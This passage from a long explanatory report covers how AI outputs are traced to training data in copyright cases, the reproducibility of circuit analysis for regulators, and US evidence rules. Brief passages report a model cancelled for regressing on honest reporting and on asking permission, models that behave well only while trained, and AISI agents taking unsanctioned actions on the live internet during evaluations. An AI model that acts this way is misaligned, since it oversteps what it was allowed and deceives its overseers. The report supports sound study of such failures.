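The method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Goblin metaphors were probably far more common than that by GPT-5.4, but a human or automated auditor would still have had to recognise a charming metaphor as a fault.

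In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before it acted, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). OpenAI also now publishes reports of misbehaviour even when it has not yet explained or fixed the problem, under a policy described in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026). Had that policy applied in November 2025, OpenAI could have reported the 175% rise about five months before it published the cause.

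## Song lyrics and news articles in court: tracing an output to training data

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it has the records of its own training. People who sue an AI company usually start with only the model's outputs. In a case about the lyrics of nine German songs, the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) decided in November 2025 how much such outputs can prove.

The claimant was GEMA, a society that licenses music on behalf of composers, lyricists and publishers. It accused OpenAI of reproducing the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and of keeping copies of them inside the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The court agreed on both points.

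### How GEMA tested ChatGPT

The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), describes how GEMA's lawyers tested ChatGPT. They gave it a song's title and asked for the lyrics, then for the author, the chorus and the first two verses. They used several accounts, built custom versions of the chatbot on GPT-4o, and switched off web search, so ChatGPT could not have looked the lyrics up.

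The answers contained many mistakes. ChatGPT gave the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" exactly but made up the first verse. It got the first four lines (15 words) of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" right and added invented text. It reproduced large parts of the lyrics for five of the nine songs.

OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked these answers by trying its prompts repeatedly and by telling the custom chatbots that they were experts who knew every song lyric. It also objected that the answers were inconsistent and that nearly all were hallucinations because they differed from the original wording.

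To show that users can steer a model into producing lyrics, OpenAI wrote a riddle with 13 small tasks, such as calculating six times six and giving the surname of a German goalkeeper. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA, because the riddle spelled out the lyrics almost word by word, whereas GEMA's prompts contained little more than a title.

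The court also ruled out chance, given the length and complexity of the lyrics. A rough calculation supports this even for the 15 words of "Männer". If a model that had never seen the song had a one in five chance of guessing each word, it would get all 15 right about once in 30 billion attempts, so repeated prompting can't explain the match. The number of attempts would matter much more for estimating how often ordinary users receive lyrics.

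GEMA didn't have to prove that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, because OpenAI did not dispute it. The case would have been harder if OpenAI had. According to the judgment, researchers who don't know the training data can measure the probability a model assigns to each word, since models tend to assign very high probabilities to text they have memorised.

### From an output to a copy in the model

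OpenAI's main defence, which it also gave the Canadian privacy regulators, was that a model learns patterns from its whole training set and stores no particular text. It argued that nobody could point to a set of numbers in the model that represented "Männer", and that the model calculates the probability of a particular sequence of words only when it processes a prompt.

The court held that nobody needs to locate the copy. EU copyright law covers reproduction by any means and in any form, including an MP3 file, which discards part of the original recording. The court also compared the model to a type of JPEG file that scatters a picture's information. It left open exactly how memorisation works, because simple prompts were enough to retrieve recognisable lyrics.

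This inference is strong for the passages that ChatGPT reproduced exactly. But the court also found that the model had absorbed the lyrics completely, which is harder to reconcile with the invented verses. GEMA argued that the model held the full text and that random sampling introduced the errors. If measurements showed that the model assigned a high probability to each word of the real verses, GEMA would probably be right. The court relied on comparing the texts instead.

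OpenAI also invoked an exception that allows companies to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works for patterns. Förster's (2026) slides on the ruling set out the court's three phases: preparing the data, training the model and using it. The exception can cover copies made while preparing the data, but the court held that it didn't cover lyrics memorised during training. GEMA's *Europe’s first landmark ruling on AI* presents the decision more broadly, as requiring a licence to train and operate ChatGPT. The judgment partly supports that reading, because the court added that the exception doesn't cover training on protected works if companies can't prevent memorisation.

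The court held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the outputs because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the model. A user who provoked an output might be responsible instead. GEMA's simple prompts were therefore both evidence of memorisation and a reason to hold OpenAI liable.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringements, disclose their extent and the revenue from them, and pay damages to be calculated later. It refused a six-month grace period. GEMA had warned OpenAI a year earlier, and OpenAI estimated that training a new model would take six months. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

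OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, so the appeal court would need the company's help to repeat GEMA's test on that model. A regulator might need similar help in Holmen's case.

GEMA won again in the same court on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, a US company whose model generates music. The judgment, LG München I (2026), forbids Suno from copying five musical works and the chorus of a sixth, including for training in the United States. Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must also pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court again compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file and considered research on extracting training data from models. Because both rulings came from the same court, the second is weak evidence that other judges will agree.

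### Why a London court found no copy

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, accused Stability of using millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them. Its main remaining copyright argument was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK.

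Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a downloadable model could be an infringing copy, but only if it had contained a copy at some point. She found that Stable Diffusion had never stored Getty's photographs, and Getty did not dispute this. Getty argued instead that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying.

Much of the difference between the London and Munich rulings therefore comes from the facts. In Munich, nobody disputed that the model had been trained on nine known texts, and its outputs matched them. The London court did not find that anyone could retrieve a particular photograph from the model. If Getty had proved that someone could, the judge's reasoning would not necessarily have protected Stability.

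The courts also applied different laws. The Munich court applied a broad right against reproduction in any form, while the London court interpreted a British rule about dealing in infringing copies. The judges also described models differently. Smith saw the weights as the product of patterns learned in training, much as OpenAI did in Munich, where the court found this irrelevant once lyrics could be retrieved. The Freelance reports that the Suno ruling "directly contradicted" the London judgment. The two courts' descriptions of models do contradict each other, but the courts were judging different evidence.

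Getty did win a narrow point on trade marks, because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated images with Getty's watermarks. A watermark appears on many photographs, so a model can learn to draw it without being able to reproduce any one of them. A watermark in a generated image is therefore weak evidence that the model memorised a particular photograph, though it is good evidence that Getty's images influenced the model. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

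### News articles and 20 million conversations

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. An exhibit to its complaint contained 100 examples in which GPT-4, given the opening of a *Times* article, continued with long passages nearly identical to the original.

OpenAI replied that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the results, which OpenAI called highly anomalous. It also said that ordinary people don't use ChatGPT this way. The *Times* answered that it had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

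Prompting a model with the start of an article is a good way to find out whether it has memorised the rest, and making many attempts doesn't make a long exact match much more likely to be a coincidence. But this test can't measure how often readers get articles from ChatGPT instead of from the newspaper. That matters because US courts consider harm to the market for the original work when deciding whether a use is fair.

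Chat logs can help answer the second question. The *Times* and other publishers asked for a large sample of ChatGPT conversations, and the dispute narrowed to 20 million conversations dating from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations related to the publishers' works, arguing that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case and that disclosure would invade users' privacy. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

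Even on OpenAI's figure of 0.01%, the sample contains 2,000 relevant conversations. The irrelevant conversations are useful too, because calculating a rate requires the total. If the sample is random and contains no copied article, the publishers could be 95% confident that fewer than about one conversation in 6.7 million contained one. A search designed by OpenAI could also miss passages that ChatGPT had slightly reworded.

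The logs are limited as evidence. They cover models that OpenAI has since replaced, and the publishers can't tell from the logs alone whether an article came from the model's weights, because ChatGPT could sometimes search the web. They would need to know whether a search ran before each answer. GEMA avoided this problem by switching search off. The publishers' case is still pending.

### Matching texts and testing memory

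The easiest way to connect an output with training data is to look for the same words in both. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. It finds every passage of an answer that appears word for word in the training data and keeps the longest and most unusual ones. It then retrieves documents that contain these passages and ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the whole conversation. This takes a few seconds, although the training data contains trillions of tokens.

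A match shows that an output resembles a training document. The model might have written the same thing without that document, since a common phrase may occur in millions of others, and OLMoTrace's developers warn against treating a match as evidence that the document changed the output. OLMoTrace also works only for someone who has the training data, which OpenAI does not publish.

Some tools present similar training documents as influences on a model's output. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes an "Influence Tracing" feature that retrieves the training documents most similar to the user's prompt. Because the search uses only the prompt, it would return the same documents whatever the model answered. The results can suggest where to look, but they can't establish what influenced the answer.

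Showing that a model has memorised a passage requires testing the model. Researchers commonly give it the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, found that models reproduce more of their training data when they are larger, when the text occurs more often in the data and when the prompt is longer. A good test also includes similar passages that were not in the training data. If the model completes those equally well, it is probably predicting the text from context.

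A single run can miss memorised text because the model picks words partly by chance. Researchers can instead calculate the probability that the model will produce the whole continuation. If a model gives each of the next 50 tokens a probability of 99%, it will reproduce the passage word for word about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, it will do so about once in 200 attempts. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues used this method in 2025 on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. They found that 42% of the first Harry Potter book was in 50-token passages that the model had at least an even chance of reproducing.

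### Influence functions

Neither kind of test shows which training example made an output more likely. For that, researchers often use influence functions, a tool from statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to machine learning in 2017. They estimate what would happen if one example were missing from the training data:

change in loss on *y* ≈ (1/*N*) · ∇L(*y*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(*z*)

Here *y* is the output, *z* is the training example and *N* is the number of training examples. L is the loss, which is higher when the model gives a text a lower probability. ∇L(*y*) is the gradient, a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number is how quickly the loss on the output would rise if that weight increased. ∇L(*z*) is the corresponding list for the training example.

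H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. The faster it changes, the less removing one example would shift the weights. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, converts the removed example's gradient into an estimate of how far the weights would shift without it. The raised T means that the calculation multiplies the two sides entry by entry and adds the results. If the total is positive, the output would be less likely without the example.

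In a toy model with one weight and 100 training examples, suppose the gradients for the output and one training example are 2 and 3, and H is 4. Removing that example raises the loss on the output by (2 × 3) / (4 × 100) = 0.015, which makes the output about 1.5% less likely. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

The formula also assumes that training has settled at a single best set of weights, but companies don't train language models that way. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Prototype Language Models* that the estimates can disagree with actual retraining and can change with the model's size or the order of its data. Two training runs on the same data also produce somewhat different models, so part of an example's estimated effect in one run may be random variation.

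### Checking the estimates by retraining

The reference test for a training example's influence on an output is to remove the example, retrain the model in the same way and measure how the output's probability changes. Researchers also use retraining to judge whether a model has forgotten deleted data. Testing every example would require several training runs for each one to average out chance. OpenAI estimates that a new model takes six months, so even one such comparison would be a large undertaking.

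Retraining can also give a misleading answer if someone removes too little. Suppose the training data contains 300 pages with the same lyrics, each from a different website. Removing any one page would change almost nothing, but removing all 300 might stop the model from reproducing the song. An expert therefore has to decide whether the question concerns one page, one website or every copy of the work.

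Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, tried to reduce the computation needed for attribution by starting from the output. Their method, DABGO, makes one copy of the model more likely to produce the output and another less likely. It then searches for the training texts on which the two copies differ most. They tested it on two small models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on books from Project Gutenberg.

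Their main test gives the model one further training step on the 20 texts that a method considers most influential and measures how much the probability of the output changes:

| Method | How it selects texts | Change on Wikipedia | Change on Gutenberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | By chance | 8.9% | 42.8% |
| BM25 | Shared words | 68.3% | 104.4% |
| Gecko | Similar meaning | 14.5% | 258.5% |
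| TrackStar | Approximate influence function | 10.3% | 60.6% |
| DABGO | Adjusting the model towards and away from the output | 76.7% | 470.7% |

Matching words did nearly as well as DABGO on Wikipedia, and better when each method could pick only one text. It fell far behind on the books, where style mattered more. TrackStar, tested without one of its refinements, barely beat random selection on Wikipedia. The measure counts increases and decreases alike, so a high score doesn't show that the selected texts made the output more likely.

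The researchers then checked the methods by retraining the model, using four generated texts from the Gutenberg experiment. They removed the 20, 50 or 100 training texts that each method ranked highest and retrained the model without them. Removing DABGO's choices consistently lowered the output's likelihood more than removing the other methods' choices did. This is the right kind of check, but four generated texts and a small model are weak evidence of how DABGO would perform on GPT-4o. The check also removed training texts in groups, so it can't confirm the influence of any single one.

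### Models built for tracing

Another approach is to design the model so that its outputs are easier to trace, much as Rudin wants lenders to use readable credit models. Ley and colleagues built language models with 130 million to 1.6 billion weights that form each prediction partly from a small number of prototypes. A prototype is a learned pattern that training keeps close to a group of similar passages in the data. For each possible next token, the model computes a score:

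score = leftover + Σ (*aᵢ* × *sᵢ*)

In this sum, *aᵢ* is how strongly prototype *i* is active and *sᵢ* is how much it favours the token. An investigator can identify which prototypes contributed, look up the training passages near them and switch a prototype off to see whether the output changes. The leftover is the part of the score that the prototypes don't explain, so a large leftover means the trace is incomplete.

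On standard tests, these models matched ordinary ones of the same size or came within 2.5 percentage points on average. Attribution was about 500 times faster than with conventional methods using the same memory. That speed doesn't show that the attributions are accurate, however, and a prototype leads to a group of similar passages. A copyright claimant would usually need attribution to whole documents, which Ley and colleagues list under limitations and future work.

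Guide Labs, a company that also worked on the prototype models, has built a larger model, Steerling-8B, that links each output to parts of the prompt, to human-readable concepts such as topics, and to training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The paper describes the link to training data as retrieving similar texts, which would show only resemblance without a further test. Companies may also be able to add some tracing to a model they have already trained. Ley and colleagues attached prototypes to an existing model, although training everything together from scratch gave clearer prototypes. Only OpenAI could try this on GPT-4o, because the company doesn't publish the model's weights.

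### What each legal question needs

Copyright cases raise several questions that call for different evidence:

| Legal question | What the claimant has to show | Suitable evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the company copy the work for training? | The work was in the training data | Dataset records or an admission |
| Does an output infringe? | The output resembles protected parts of the work and isn't an independent creation | A comparison of the texts, plus proof that the model trained on the work |
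| Does the model contain a copy? | Memorisation | Simple prompts without web search, or tests with the start of the text |
| Does the model harm the market for the work? | How often users get a substitute for it | A random sample of chat logs, and sales data |
| Which source led to the output? | Causal influence | Retraining, or an estimate checked against it |

The last question has mattered least so far. GEMA did not have to identify the website from which GPT-4o learned "Männer", because the court held that the data mining exception didn't cover the memorised lyrics. If the appeal court disagrees, the source could become important, because rights holders can opt out of the exception. OpenAI trained on Common Crawl, a freely accessible collection of web data, and maintains that each of the nine lyrics came from a page that did not block Common Crawl's crawler. GEMA argues that OpenAI would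 have to show this for every page it used. Records of what the crawler collected would settle that dispute better than an influence function could.

Causal influence would matter more if AI companies paid rights holders according to how much their works contributed to each output. Who got paid would then depend on the method used to measure contribution. On the Gutenberg books, the texts selected by matching words and those selected by DABGO had very different effects on the output. Nobody can yet afford to retrain a commercial model to find out which method is more accurate.

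## Circuit analysis in a regulatory file: whether two analysts agree

Two experts who trace an output to training data can reach different answers because they chose different methods. Experts who look for the cause inside the model face the same problem, and European regulators may soon receive their findings. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to keep a technical file, though the EU has postponed this duty to December 2027. In the file, the provider must describe the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms (Annex IV, point 2(b)) and assess the technical measures people need to interpret the outputs (point 2(e)).

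Neither point specifies a method. SCHUFA could describe the logic of its new score by listing the twelve criteria and their points. The provider of a large language model has no such list. It can describe how it trained the model, but that doesn't explain how the model gets from an input to an answer. Circuit analysis might help explain this, because researchers use it to pick out a small part of the network and test whether that part produces a given behaviour. They can do much of this with existing software.

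A regulator could rely on the result only if a second competent analyst, given the same model and software, would file a compatible one. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether that happens.

### How researchers find a circuit

Much of the research uses GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and one simple task. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with the right name, Mary.

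GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's, and one MLP, which processes each position separately. Every component takes the outputs of earlier components as input. Mahale counts 32,491 connections between components. A circuit is a subset of these connections.

To find one, an analyst first measures Mary's lead over John in the model's output, usually as the difference between the scores the model gives the two names. The analyst then writes a corrupted prompt, for example by changing the second "John" to "Anna", so that the sentence no longer favours either name. The next step, ablation, applies the change-one-factor test to a single connection. The analyst runs the original prompt again but replaces the signal on that connection with its signal from the corrupted prompt. If Mary's lead shrinks, the connection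 helped to produce it.

Testing 32,491 connections one at a time is slow, so analysts usually estimate the effects:

effect of a connection ≈ (corrupted signal − original signal) · gradient

Both signals are lists of numbers. The gradient measures how quickly the preference for Mary changes as each of those numbers changes, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the results, as in influence functions. Software can compute the gradients for all the connections together, so the method needs a few runs instead of thousands.

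The analyst ranks the connections by estimated effect and keeps those above a threshold as the circuit. To check the result, the analyst can ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the model still answers "Mary".

Kevin Wang and colleagues, who introduced the task in 2022, worked out what the parts of their circuit do. They report that some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to turn attention away from John, and a last group copies the remaining name. A regulator could learn something from this description, whereas automated discovery alone returns only a list of connections.

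### The same model under 15,840 combinations of settings

Each step involves choices that have several defensible options in published work. Mahale varied seven of these choices, using only options from published implementations: how to score the connections, what to put in place of a signal, how to corrupt the prompt, how to measure success, where to set the threshold, how to phrase the prompt, and which random sample of test sentences to use.

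Mahale pre-registered the experiment, fixing the plan and the pass marks before the main run. The plan covered 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven scoring methods crashed every time because of an error in the software library. Mahale excluded that method instead of repairing it, since the library was part of what the experiment was testing, and 15,840 combinations remained. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

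A program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file. The statement said whether the circuit lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on how many components it touched. The 7,561 statements divided as follows:

| Main location | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
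| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The two most common statements contradict each other. One attributes the behaviour to a large set of components in the early layers, and the other to a few in the late layers.

Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two different combinations of settings lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

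*N* is the number of combinations, *n* is the number that led to a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. If six of ten analysts file one statement and four file another, the flip rate is 1 − (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or about 53%. The flip rate for the table above is 73.2%, and the maximum with nine possible statements is about 89%.

Mahale also proposes a rule for when a provider may file a statement. The provider lists the defensible settings, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. It may file the most common statement only if enough of the settings lead to it. Mahale tried thresholds of 95%, 90% and 80%. The most common statement came from 41.1% of the settings, so it failed all three.

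### What a common standard would fix

A standards body could try to solve this by prescribing some of the settings. Mahale calculated how much disagreement would remain:

| What is held fixed | Flip rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random sample of test sentences | 73.1% |
| Wording of the prompt | 72.3% |
| Corruption of the prompt | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Scoring method | 70.2% |
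| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Measure of success (the metric) | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also removed from the statement | 27.1% |

The choice of metric matters most, but analysts required to use the same one would still disagree more often than not. The 59.4% rate also mostly reflects one of the four metrics, comprehensiveness, which measures how much damage removing the circuit does. Comprehensiveness accounts for about 77% of the pairs behind that rate because it yielded a circuit in nearly every combination, while sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone, failed to yield one in 78% of them. The rate under another prescribed metric could be quite different.

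Circuit size makes a bigger difference. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and much of the disagreement arose because small and large circuits led to different statements. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and reduced the statement to early, middle or late, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. That is above the 20% threshold Mahale had set in advance for calling a statement unstable, but it might not break the filing rule. If 84% of analysts filed one statement and 16% filed another, the flip rate would be about 27%, and the majority statement would meet the 80% requirement.

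When the statement includes circuit size, the flip rate among same-size pairs is almost unchanged at 27.5%, but it varies widely by size. Mahale found that circuits with 10 connections disagreed in 45% of pairs, while those with 10,000 never disagreed. These two sizes account for almost nine tenths of the same-size pairs. If at least 80% of analysts file the same statement, the flip rate can't exceed 36%. Seven of the ten sizes Mahale examined were above that, so the statement would fail the loosest filing requirement at most sizes.

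The agreement means little at the largest sizes. Mahale also drew random sets of connections of the same sizes and turned them into statements. Those with 1,000 or more connections all led to the same statement, because they touched every attention head and MLP in the model. A standard that prescribed circuits of 10,000 connections would make analysts agree, but their shared statement might describe only the layout of GPT-2 small.

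The comparison also shows that pooling circuits of different sizes can mislead. Across all sizes, the random circuits had a flip rate of 67.7%, which makes them look more consistent than the discovered ones. With size held fixed, the discovered circuits are more consistent, with a flip rate of 27.5% compared with 42.3% for the random ones. As Mahale says, circuit discovery does find something real about the model.

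### Whether different circuits do the same work

In the median pair, the two circuits shared only 4% of the connections found in either. The analysts may still have found the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied the input while keeping the task the same and found that structurally different circuits carried out the same computation.

Mahale replies by comparing the circuits' behavior, measured by whether each one gives the right answer on each test sentence. On average, two circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, meaning both were right or both were wrong. Some agreement is expected by chance, since two circuits that are each right half the time at random will agree on about half the sentences. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The circuits scored 0.015, and Mahale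 concludes that they are not interchangeable.

That counters the claim that the circuits behave identically, but it doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. The smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so their successes may have been largely accidental, and two circuits containing fragments of the same mechanism could still succeed on different sentences. The largest were right about 95% of the time and agreed on about 92% of sentences. Their kappa was low because they failed on different sentences, but failures were a small part of their behaviour. A better test would change the input in a way whose effect one proposed mechanism predicts, such as repeating Mary's name instead of John's, and check whether both circuits respond as predicted.

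The objection does little to reassure someone reading a technical file. Even if the analysts found the same mechanism, they filed contradictory accounts of where it is. Filing a description of what the circuit does, closer to the one Wang and colleagues gave, would fix this.

### How far the result reaches

Mahale's program could not write such a description. It reports location and size, which Mahale calls the choice in the paper most open to attack. Ten other ways of treating size gave flip rates between 57% and 77%, so the result doesn't depend on exactly where the program draws the line between sparse and distributed. A separate statement, written for the person affected by a decision, named the part of the input that mattered most. Even its simplest form, which had only two versions, flipped in 39.5% of pairs. But if two analysts both reported that the model detects the repeated name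 and copies the other one, they would agree on what matters most, and the program could still record them as contradicting each other.

The 73.2% is also not the chance that two real experts would disagree. Mahale gives every combination of settings equal weight, whereas real analysts probably stay close to the defaults in popular software and would discard a circuit that gets half the sentences wrong. Mahale considers the figure a lower bound because the software lacks some defensible options, but adding options that favour the most common statement would lower the figure.

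The experiment covers one task and one model, GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. Mahale had planned to repeat it on Pythia-160m, another small model, but had not done so when the paper appeared. The results don't show how often analysts of a commercial model would disagree. After this experiment, though, a provider that files a circuit analysis of such a model can no longer assume that its analyst's settings made no difference, and bears the burden of showing it.

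The filing rule lets the provider list the defensible settings, so the provider could leave out those that lead to a different statement, much as a lender could choose a convenient comparison group for Shapley values. A regulator would have to set the list or have someone independent review it. Even then, a statement that passes the rule would be reproducible but could still be wrong.

When evidence leaves several explanations open, Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified under all of them. A regulator deciding whether a credit model may go on sale would probably reach the same decision if the circuit were in early or late layers. But if one analyst reported that the model relies on income and another that it relies on postcode, the disagreement could change the decision.

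### Whether accurate readings help to correct errors

Reproducibility would matter less if explanations of a model's internals proved useful in practice, for example by helping developers fix mistakes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave language models 400 patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, recognised the hazard in 65 of those 144 cases in its answers.

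The researchers then trained a probe on the model's activations. Given one hazardous and one harmless case, the probe ranked the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. They concluded that the model represents the danger far better than its answers suggest.

They tried several ways of using this information to correct the 79 hazards Qwen had missed. The best method added the average difference between caught and missed hazards to the model's activations. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had caught. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5, while a random change corrected 7. Another method identified 3,695 internal features associated with hazards, but strengthening the top 20 changed none of the model's verdicts.

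The researchers also tested Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model that works through human-readable concepts. On the cases written by doctors, adjusting the concepts linked to hazards corrected 17 of 85 misses but undid 25 of 47 correct detections, which was no better than adjusting random concepts.

The 98.2% may overstate what the model represents. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from cases a doctor wrote for the study, while most of the harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only which set a case came from would score about 83%. The failed corrections don't depend on the 98.2%. They are a warning to regulators who assume that a provider able to read an error inside a model can also remove it. An accurate reading could still serve as an alarm that sends a case to a nurse.

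Defenders of interpretability research accept much of this criticism. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, concede that successful applications are a small fraction of the literature, and that rewording the prompt or training the model further often steers it better than interpretability methods do. They add that developers need findings that are easier to understand than "layers 7 and 9 interact together". Most methods also require access to the weights, which the companies with the most powerful models rarely give.

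They argue for continuing because ordinary tests can detect a failure but can't show where it came from. Even a partial explanation can rule out some hypotheses and narrow the search for a repair. They cite work in which influence functions identified harmful examples in a robot's training data, and the robot then matched the best published results using 33% of the data. They also doubt that anyone can credibly claim a model is incapable of deception without understanding how it reaches decisions.

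*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly argues that internal evidence should supplement behavioural tests. Training and testing based on behaviour may fail against a model that behaves well only while it is being trained. The survey also lists false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of the approach. This is a good argument for using circuit analysis to generate hypotheses that other tests can check, but a weaker one for a regulator to accept a circuit as the explanation in a technical file.

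### What US courts ask of expert methods

Points 2(b) and 2(e) of Annex IV require a description and an assessment but set no test for whether the method behind them is reliable. US federal courts apply such a test to expert evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. The Court suggested asking whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards govern its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

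Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains four requirements derived from that case. Expert testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the facts at hand. The party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets all four.

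An expert who presented a circuit analysis would do well on some of the *Daubert* questions, because researchers can test circuits by ablation and have published the methods at scientific conferences. The questions about error rates and standards would be harder to answer. If only one of Mahale's nine statements is right, at least 59% of the usable combinations led to a wrong statement, and analysts have no agreed standard for choosing settings. The opposing lawyer could ask the expert to repeat the analysis with other defensible settings. An expert who had already done so and got the same answer throughout would be much more convincing.

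### What became of proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses. It doesn't clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert witness, for example through a technician who ran a facial recognition program but doesn't know how it works. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to cover such cases by applying Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence. Rule 707 would not govern a circuit analysis that an expert presents in person, because Rule 702 already does.

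The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The American Association for Justice objected that the rule could catch routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. The Department of Justice thought that Rule 702 already covered the problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

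Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules rewrote it but recommended no action (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). In June the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed (LCJ, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

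Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, goes further in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026), writing that the proposal "did not survive" public comment. He would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to cover what an AI system told them. The committee had doubted that hearsay law would work, because its usual remedy is cross-examining the speaker and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

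The rewritten draft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional cases. Under a draft note, judges would consider whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, what records the system keeps, and whether the other side and independent evaluators have access to the system.

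Under the draft note, judges should usually find that a party offering an AI result that nobody can explain has not shown the method to be reliable. The party could overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by producing validation studies with a low error rate. A party with strong validation studies might therefore not need a circuit analysis.

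## AI agents that broke into real systems: reconstructing why

An AI agent's attack on a third party happens once, over hours or days, and investigators have to work backwards from the record it leaves, whereas an expert who doubts a circuit analysis can run it again on the same sentences.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to reconstruct why some AI agents went outside the exercise during an evaluation in July 2026. It had set the agents "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player searches a simulated network for a hidden piece of data. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's count of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 runs.

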